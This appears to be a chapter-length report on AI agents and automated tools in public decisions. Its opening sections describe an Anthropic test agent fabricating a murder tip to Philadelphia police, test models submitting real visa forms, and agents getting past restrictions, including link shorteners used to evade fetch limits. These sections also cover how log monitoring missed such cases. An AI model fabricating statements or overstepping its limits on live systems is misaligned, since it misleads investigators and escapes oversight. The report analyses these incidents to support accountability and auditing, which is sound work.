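On 18 July 2026, an AI agent submitted a message it had made up to a Philadelphia police website. The message read as if it came from a possible witness in an unsolved murder. Nobody had a chance to check it before it reached the police, whereas a person could have checked each of the police reports and court orders before it became official.

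The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that the American company Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. Anthropic was testing the model, and no government had deployed it. The message never reached an investigator or affected a decision. On the four-degree scale, the agent still counts as having acted, because it chose the task, wrote the false statement and sent it with no one watching.

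### The tip

Anthropic had set the model to work "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On each page, the model had to think of something a visitor might do and then do it. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about open cases. It described a killing and had a tip form.

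Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message. The model began, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" around the street named on the page, though the page gave no description of the killer. The model asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant but left the name and contact fields blank.

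That gap might not have exposed the tip as false. A detective could have assumed that the witness had heard a description elsewhere, or that the words referred to a suspect the police already had in mind. Vague tips make confirmation bias easier because readers can fill in the details themselves.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives most of the dates.

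| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and shuts down the test process |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet |
| 9 October | The police and Anthropic each publish an account |

The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days. The other nine are harder to excuse, because by then the company knew that the tip records in a murder case contained a false witness statement.

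In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this and the other cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". The police account supports that judgment for the tip. A filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, where staff would have vetted it, and the police saw no sign of a breach of their systems. They added that their safeguards did not make the incident less serious. The two views are compatible, because the harm was small only as a result of those safeguards.

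The tip also stayed on file. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that it went into police records while the email announcing it went to spam, and that the police later found it in the website's records. If Anthropic had never noticed, a detective reopening the case in five years, or a retrieval agent searching the file, might have found the tip. It would have been like the note on page 31 of the Hollis file, but without a later letter withdrawing it, like the one on page 96.

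### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them, Fortune reports. The company did not name the agency.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that one of Anthropic's test models had sent 19 applications for non-immigrant visas in August and one in May, through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and the model did not hack or compromise the department's systems. These are very probably the forms described in Anthropic's report, although that is an inference.

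Other details are less certain. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, describes the applications as incomplete and reports that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load. The official's reported remarks confirm the number of applications and what happened to them, but not that they were incomplete or why the model was on the real site. If Cross is right, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy and used the real form when the copy wasn't available.

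### Why the model did not stop

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The report's other examples mostly fit this description. In one, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. In another, a model used link-shortening services to get around limits on the web pages it could fetch. The visa applications also fit, if the practice form had failed.

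The tip fits less well because nothing blocked the model from sending it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open an account, log in to one, give out personal data or send anything "destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A polite message to the police breaks none of these rules unless "destructive" covers misleading a murder inquiry, and the word more naturally suggests deleting something. Leaving the name and contact fields blank even looks like obedience to the rule on personal data. The model may have followed its instructions as written and still given the police a false witness statement.

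The rest of the explanation is inference. The model's job was to perform tasks, and the obvious task on a page with a tip form is to send a tip. Ending a run with "nothing suitable to do here" might have looked like a failure, though it is unclear whether Anthropic scored these runs that way. A tip has to include information about the killing. The model had none, so it made up a plausible sentence, much as the models in the Mount Sinai experiments elaborated on diseases that don't exist.

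The model also had little evidence of whether a form was for practice. A copy can have the same fields and button as the original and differ only in where the answers go. No person had to approve the submission. An agent can fill in a form and then abandon it without affecting anyone, but it can't take back a tip once the police have it.

Anthropic thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network's limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures, according to a Korean summary of its report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). It also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it relies on training and classifiers (programs that detect risky behaviour) as well as instructions. Blocking the submit button would be more reliable than a better-worded rule, because the block wouldn't depend on how a model interprets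 "destructive".

The New York Times wrote that the agents were "acting on their own", in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). This is true in that nobody approved the submissions, but people at Anthropic had sent the model to random live pages and left it free to submit what it wrote there. The false tip was therefore at least as much the fault of the test's design as of the model.

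### What the search of the logs found, and what it could miss

Anthropic found the tip by searching its own records of what the model had done. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice system and is not supposed to have internet access. Anthropic then extended the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including some where the company had deliberately allowed it. It looked for serious break-ins first, found no new ones, and then searched for milder cases. This order probably explains part of the 72 days.

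Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of Claude breaking into outside systems but missed a fourth, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth break-in among them.

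It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the tip. It is unclear whether the tip's transcript was among the 481 million. If it was, the reviewer may have read it and moved on, because the reviewer was looking for break-ins and the tip was a courteous message sent through a public form.

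False statements are also harder to spot in a log than break-ins. The tip would look like a completed task, because the model found a form, filled it in and submitted it. A reviewer would have to ask who the "I" in the message was, or go back to the page and notice that it contains no description. If the reviewer is another version of the same model, it may miss the problem too.

The police and the State Department have confirmed the submissions they received, so Anthropic is not the only source for those. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs that went wrong, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model submits a false form once in a hundred runs or once in a million. Anthropic is still searching a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, as well as its staff's own use of Claude and the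 settings in which it trains the model, and says it will report what it finds.

### What Anthropic and the White House did

Besides closing down the test process, Anthropic added a validation step for future tests, the police said. It is changing how it trains its models, and it has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that new tooling blocked every case Anthropic described. Blocking those cases is a minimum requirement, since the company already knew about them. The number of unfamiliar cases the tooling blocks would be more informative.

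Switching off the internet stops these tests from sending out more false tips, but it also makes them less realistic. Customers use Claude on live websites, and a test on copies may not show how the model behaves when a page fails to load or requires something unexpected. Anthropic could keep some of the realism by letting models read live pages while diverting anything they submit to a dummy server.

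The White House responded on 9 October through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created five days earlier, according to Cross. In the statement that Curi and colleagues published, the task force called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and said this was "not optional". Until then, the administration's approach had been voluntary, at least in name. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face.

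A duty to disclose helps only after a company knows what its agent has done. In Philadelphia, it could have shortened the nine days but not the 72 days before them. To shorten those 72 days, the government would have to require companies to check, within a set time, what their agents submit to real websites.

### If such submissions became common

A police force can easily handle one false tip, but the workload grows if many developers' and customers' agents start filling in public forms. Suppose a tip line receives 1,000 genuine tips a month, and its filter stops 95% of agents' false tips but also discards 2% of the genuine ones. Detectives would then read 980 genuine tips, plus the 5% of false tips that get through.

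| False tips from agents per month | False tips that reach detectives | Share of tips read that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 34% |

A stricter filter might stop 99.5% of the false tips but discard 15% of the genuine ones. With 10,000 false tips a month, it would lower the last figure in the table to about 6%, but it would also discard another 130 genuine tips every month. Some of those would come from frightened witnesses who left the contact fields blank, as the model did.

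Requiring proof of identity would keep out most agents, but it would also deter the witnesses anonymous tip lines exist to reach. A better option might be to give each sender a random code for returning to the site, where detectives could leave follow-up questions. A real witness could then answer questions such as which way someone ran while staying anonymous. An agent that has moved on to another web page will probably never return, and if it does, police can compare its answers with details they haven't published. Some honest witnesses won't return either, so police should lower the priority of unanswered tips rather than delete them.

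False submissions could also distort statistics. In Ensign and colleagues' policing model, residents' reports limited the feedback loop. Reports invented by agents would weaken this effect, so police forces should keep unverified online submissions out of their forecasts.

Unlike tip lines, benefit offices already know who their claimants are, so they can require a login on their portals and confirm any important change through a separate channel. If an agent submitted a form saying that Mrs Hollis had started work, the office could write to her and keep paying until she answered or a set period ran out. The delay would occasionally lead to an overpayment, but the office could recover it, whereas wrongly stopping her payments could leave her without rent money.

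Portals shouldn't block every agent. Some people will want one because they have a disability or struggle with official English, and the British government plans to offer a helper of its own. A portal could instead ask an agent to identify itself and the person it acts for, and have that person approve the finished form. This would work only with agents whose developers cooperate, so portals would still need the separate confirmation.

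Agencies could also offer developers a reliable practice version of each form, at a separate address that can't send anything to the live system. And they need a way to withdraw a false submission. If every form returned a receipt number and the agent logged it, a developer that discovered a mistake could tell the agency which record to mark as false, and the agency could trace any summary or decision that had used it.

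## AI in US public health programmes: contracts, treatment approvals and prescriptions

Federal and state governments in the US have used AI systems in health programmes. In 2025, an AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) recommended contracts for cancellation. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people and some disabled people, began using private companies equipped with AI to decide whether it would pay for certain treatments. The same month, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions, at first with a doctor checking its work.

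### Two thousand "munchable" contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and relies on contractors for services from nursing homes to internet access. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started at VA on 17 March. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then led by Elon Musk, and by his second day had a first version of a tool to flag contracts. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, later obtained the code and the contracts it flagged.

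The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI language model twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract's number and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. The model's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care.

Both times, the model received only the beginning of the document. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces a line of code that cuts the text after 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words or roughly five pages, "to stay within token limits". In Mrs Hollis's file, the tool would have stopped long before the false note on page 31 and the letter on page 96. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that VA was already paying for. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much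 text.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica, this happened because the model sometimes received an outdated version of a contract and sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. The cut-off probably made the second mistake more common, because if the true value came after it, every number the model received was wrong. It is not known how many of the errors arose this way. VA could have avoided all of them by taking the values from USAspending, a public database.

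Simple arithmetic would also have exposed the problem. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would total $37.4 billion. The Department of Veterans Affairs put the total value of its nearly 90,000 contracts at just over $67 billion in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), so about 1% of the contracts would have accounted for more than half the money.

In the second pass, the model sometimes treated missing information as a reason to cancel a contract. It had marked every field for one contract "not found", yet it called the contract munchable because it had no evidence of "direct clinical support". The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

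The instructions also became harsher as people revised them. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by a past mistake dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than ones it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough". Suppose a new rule catches 50 previously missed contracts that VA could do without, but wrongly flags another 30. Someone who checks only for missed contracts will see the improvement but not the new errors.

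### What officials did with the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" ones at the top. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He and the department said people reviewed contracts before cancelling any, and he said staff also corrected the false values.

ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA cancelled. One maintained a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another paid for the analysis of blood samples. This overlap does not show that the tool caused the cancellations. VA had begun cancelling 585 contracts in early March, before Lavingia arrived, so it could make large cuts without his code.

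They had also been reviewing contracts in a hurry. On 21 February 2025 officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions to review, clear with senior managers and report on in less than 11 hours, or more than 95 an hour across the department, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about a report by VA's inspector general. Some offices missed the deadline, and VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. An email from before Lavingia's time limited the case for keeping a contract to 255 characters. If the later reviews were anything like this, they were weak protection against a bad recommendation.

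Heckman (2026) reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the VA's contract terminations generally complied with the rules. But a termination that complies with the rules can still end a contract that a hospital needs.

In September 2026 the inspector general found that VA had terminated 435 contracts worth $1.1 billion. The department had at first reported $120.9 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). One contract action that VA had put at over $21 billion was worth $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes the wrong values to a dashboard VA had built to track the terminations, rather than to the AI tool, and also mentions staff who did not know contracting terms.

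Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King had requested the review in a letter from the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025). Among other things, they wanted to know which of the contracts Lavingia identified had been terminated. The totals don't show which ones were. The senators believe the cancellations put veterans' care at risk, while officials said they had "no negative impact", as Mordowanec (2026) reports in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. To find out who is right, someone would have to trace the cancelled services to the clinics that used them and learn what happened to the patients.

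### How a Medicare request is approved or refused

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which deals with individual patients, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run for six years. It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, neck surgery and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. One private contractor per state handles prior authorization, in which a doctor asks whether the insurer will pay before giving a treatment. Private insurers routinely require this, but traditional Medicare rarely has, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

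The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes how a request is handled. The doctor or hospital sends it with supporting medical records to the contractor, either directly or through the company that processes Medicare claims in the region. The contractor dismisses requests that fall outside the programme or lack essential details, then uses software and clinical staff to compare the rest with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

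Software alone may not refuse a treatment on medical grounds. A clinician working for the contractor must review the request and confirm that it fails the coverage rules. The guide does not require this review for approvals, so software seems to have more freedom to approve than to refuse. Contractors may also refuse requests with technical errors or too little documentation, and it is less clear how closely a clinician must check those.

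After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. But according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a provider can formally appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim. If the doctor won't risk working unpaid, neither the doctor nor the patient can appeal.

Doctors may also skip the request, treat the patient and send the bill. The contractor then reviews the records before Medicare pays. This gets the patient treated sooner but moves the financial risk to the doctor.

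### What a contractor earns from a refusal

CMS pays contractors a share of the money their refusals save. For a refused request, the payment is

payment = 0.25 × B × (1 − d) × q

Here B is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, and d is the share of such claims in the state that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier q is 1 if the contractor has a good score on CMS's quality measures, 0.95 if the score is middling and 0.90 if it is the worst.

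Contractors earn money for refusing treatments but nothing for approving them. If a treatment costs $2,000 and Medicare already refused 10% of claims for it, a contractor earns $450 per refusal with a good quality score and $405 with the worst score. Over 1,000 refusals, the worst score would lose a contractor $45,000, which it could make up with about 111 more refusals.

Under a stronger safeguard in the rules, the contractor gets no payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, and it has to return the money if an appeal succeeds later. But the contractor still earns as much from a wrong refusal that nobody challenges as from a correct one.

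Medicare has used such incentives before. DLA Piper says earlier audits, for which CMS paid contingency fees, caused denials and a large backlog of appeals.

### Refusals and delays in the first year

CMS argues that paying doctors for each service encourages unnecessary treatment, waste and fraud, and that private insurers have reduced these problems with AI. It also wants to protect patients from procedures with little clinical support. This is a serious argument because needless surgery harms patients and wastes money.

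A study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA suggests that the programme is reducing treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the results for the first six months. Steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% compared with other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%, with no significant change in treatments outside the programme. The data include patients who aren't on Medicare. If half the patients were subject to WISeR and the rest were unaffected, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among those subject to it.

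The study does not show how much of the lost treatment was unnecessary. Some of it may have been delayed. If every patient waited four weeks longer, a 26-week count would miss about 15% of procedures, even if everyone was eventually treated. Delay can't easily explain the whole fall, because many patients in the data never needed Medicare's permission. But if the number of procedures recovers once the backlogs clear, part of the apparent saving was postponed spending.

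EFF sued for CMS's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in 2026. They include status reports that show backlogs, with contractors missing the three-day target for many requests and leaving one unanswered for 83 days. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Even so, by March doctors in Ohio were complaining of long waits and patients in pain.

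According to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, the University of Washington's hospitals reported waiting 15 to 20 days for prior authorization decisions and had almost 100 patients waiting for spinal injections. Neither source is neutral, because Cantwell opposes the programme and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay. But CMS's status reports support the general complaint about delay.

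Cantwell's office also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. The contractor refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. He has been able to walk again since the injection. His case shows that a refusal that is later reversed can leave a patient in pain for weeks, even when the contractor earns nothing from it, though one case can't establish how often this happens.

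Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, especially since the six states had unusually high rates of these procedures, according to Levin-Scherz. But between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

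EFF's account of the records omits the most useful figure, the rate at which resubmissions or appeals overturned refusals. It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the problems, and EFF reports that little is known about the systems the contractors use. A wrong refusal may begin with a language model's misreading, a tired reviewer or a lost fax, and a backlog may result from too few staff. A clinician's signature on every refusal wouldn't rule out AI's influence, because the clinician may have deferred to the system's recommendation, a tendency known as automation bias.

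Doctors and patients called the WISeR trial "horrendous" in interviews with Tahir (2026) for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) call for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. A bill introduced in December 2025 would ban WISeR and similar trials in traditional Medicare. In June 2026, congressional Democrats pressed CMS for more information about the trial, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

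### When money stands in for need

A health programme can be biased without using race, sex or any other trait if it measures the wrong thing. In the best-known example, described in a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

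The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Because the algorithm used predicted costs to judge need, it scored Black patients as needing less help. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so checking its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem.

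WISeR doesn't rank patients by cost, but it could repeat this error in a different form by using savings as a measure of unnecessary care. The payment rules count a refusal that stands as money saved, whether the patient didn't need the treatment or the doctor gave up asking. Clinics with few administrative staff are more likely to give up, and if they mostly serve poorer patients, those patients will face more of the wrong refusals.

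The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. The contractor refuses 1,000 requests from each of two groups, and 300 of the refusals in each group are wrong. Doctors get 80% of the wrong refusals overturned in group A, but only 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 300 |
| Overturned after a challenge | 240 | 120 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 60 | 180 |
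| Share of standing refusals that are wrong | 8% | 20% |

Three times as many people in group B as in group A go without treatment they should have had. If CMS measured errors by the share of refusals overturned, it would find a rate of 24% in group A and 12% in group B, and could conclude that the contractor treated group B better. If the contractor then trained its software to treat refusals that were not overturned as correct decisions, the software could learn to refuse group B more often. There is no sign in the published accounts that a contractor has done this.

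Gaps in medical records could have a similar effect. A contractor bases its decisions on the documents it receives, and someone who has seen few doctors will have fewer documents. As with the ceiling lifts, a system can easily treat missing evidence as a sign that the person has no need.

The exemption rules may widen the gap further. From July 2026, a provider can skip the reviews if it has made at least ten requests and the contractor approved 90% of them. A large hospital can reach ten requests quickly, but a small rural clinic may never do so, however good its judgement, and its patients would still face reviews.

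EFF asked CMS for any tests of the contractors' software for accuracy, bias or fabrication. Its account of those 1,000 pages describes no such test, though CMS was still releasing documents. The software could plausibly treat some groups of patients differently from others, but nobody is publicly known to have measured this. The triage experiments, in which models recommended fewer scans for low-income patients, are a good reason to test for it, but those models may have little in common with the contractors' software.

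### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, in which an AI system can eventually renew prescriptions itself. These renewals would otherwise need a licensed clinician, but Utah can relax some of its rules for companies testing AI and did so for this trial.

A patient starts on a web page that checks whether they are in Utah. The system retrieves their prescription history and shows which medicines it can renew. The patient then answers the kind of questions a doctor would ask before a renewal. If the answers raise no concern, the system sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor. At launch, it covered about 190 common medicines, excluding injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit disorder. It could renew existing prescriptions but not start new treatments.

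There is a good case for trying this. People who run out of a blood pressure medicine may go without it because they can't get or afford an appointment. Renewals are also often routine, and a doctor who spends less time on them has more time for people with new symptoms.

Under the January plan, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could work alone in that class. This should catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the system made a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that none appeared among the first 250. After 100,000 renewals, about 100 patients would have been exposed to such an error.

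The company Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, or all but about four. Urgent care patients arrive with a new complaint, whereas someone renewing a prescription may feel well, and the system has to find out whether anything has changed since a doctor last saw them. For example, some blood pressure medicines can harm a foetus, so it matters whether the system asks about pregnancy.

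Even an agreement rate measured on renewals could mislead. If doctors approve 98 of every 100 requests, a system that approved everything would agree with them 98% of the time, yet it would miss both requests that should not have been approved. The share of such requests that the system catches is much more informative. An overall rate could also hide differences between groups, for instance if the system misunderstands patients who write in a second language.

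Outside researchers have got Doctronic's chatbot to make false medical statements, though this doesn't show that the renewal system would make the same mistakes. Patients may also give the system wrong information, such as a misremembered dose, or forget to mention a new medicine. In the experiments with planted details, language models often accepted such errors and elaborated on them. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose or a dangerous combination, but probably won't know what the patient told the system or what it failed to ask.

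## How to audit an agent that takes part in public decisions

An audit is a planned examination of a system against a stated standard, by its owner or an outsider. In most of the cases so far, people found the fault without an audit. A divorced woman appealed, a drug company's lawyer read a court opinion closely, and a sergeant noticed a report that said an officer had turned into a frog.

Suppose the office that handles Mrs Hollis's renewal has an agent that searches each file, writes the summary and recommends whether to renew. To audit it, the office would decide which harm to look for, test the whole system on enough cases, trace its statements to their sources, read its logs, test the caseworkers who review its work, and keep measuring after launch.

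### Deciding which harm to measure

The office should first write down which errors the agent could make, who each could harm, and what they could lose. In a benefit renewal, the main harm is that someone who qualifies loses the benefit. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the agent recommends refusing people who qualify, overall and in each group. To measure this, the auditor needs a reliable decision to compare with the agent's, such as a fresh one by two experienced caseworkers who haven't seen the agent's work. Before seeing any results, the office should also set the highest error rate it will accept, because people can find a reason to accept almost any figure afterwards.

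This step can't protect against a harm that nobody thought to list. It can also give a misleading result if the office picks the wrong error to measure, as a dispute over an American risk score showed.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

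Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among defendants rated higher risk in ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

Both sides had their figures right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity that connects them, which is the formula from the benefit-fraud example in its usual notation:

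FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is precision, and p is the share of the group that reoffended, which was 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white ones. With the Broward figures, it gives

Black defendants: 0.514/0.486 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45

white defendants: 0.394/0.606 × 0.41/0.59 × 0.52 ≈ 0.23

If Northpointe had built a tool with a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 46% and 28%. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore comes from the difference in recorded reoffending between the groups.

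That difference needs checking too. "Reoffended" here means that the police caught and charged someone, so heavier policing of one group would raise its figure, as it did for drug arrests in Oakland. The identity holds whether or not the labels are true, so an auditor can't use it to check them.

An auditor can choose between these measures by asking who bears the harm. If a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures how often people who did nothing wrong are flagged. If a high score leads to extra care, the false negative rate matters more.

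### Testing the whole system

The office should test the agent as staff will use it, with the real search tool, instructions and file formats. Madigan and colleagues recommend evaluating a team of agents as a unit, because its members' individual biases don't predict the team's bias. Wu and colleagues advise measuring differences between groups before launch. They also advise checking the origin of every text that can steer an agent, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions.

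Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute for an audit. Rystrøm and colleagues cite a finding that only about 30% of benchmarks use realistic simulators or conditions like those in the field. They also note that studies of past failures, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, often attribute them to too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps around it. A test that gave the agent the six "relevant" passages from the Hollis file and scored only its recommendation would not show that the search had missed page 96.

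In this step, the auditor also changes one personal trait in a file and runs the file again. But a test before launch covers only the cases and conditions the auditor included, and it can leave out a lot, as a case in Amsterdam showed.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare office began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, when Dutch authorities were already facing a scandal over biased fraud detection. Caseworkers screened each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more of the applications with errors.

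Amsterdam's welfare model was much simpler than an AI agent. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of past addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

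The city then ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for this first version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
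| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam had defined fairness by the measure in the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants fared 1.3 times as badly as Dutch applicants on that measure, and 1.7 times as badly on the false positive rate in the third row. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure.

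The second and third rows differ because, by these figures, 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had something to investigate, compared with 47% of the Dutch. The city's measure divides by everyone in the group, so it understates the risk to honest members of a group with many faulty applications. The percentages also depend on investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

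People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city gave some training records more weight than others. In an invented example, investigators found problems with 30 of 50 non-Western applicants and 20 of 50 Western ones. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 25, so each of the 30 records is weighted by 25/30, or 0.83, and each of the 20 by 25/20, or 1.25. Among applicants without problems, the 20 non-Western records are weighted by 1.25 and the 30 Western ones by 0.83. Both groups then have the same rate of problems in the weighted data, so characteristics correlated with nationality are less useful for predicting problems.

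The correction seemed to work. On the same test data, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam said in its public register entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did.

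The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, called for the city to drop the experiment, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that making the model fair to migrants on average might still leave it unfair to migrant women. Lighthouse later found that reweighting had a similar side effect, widening the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, two groups the city had not compared.

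Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation than before and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted it.

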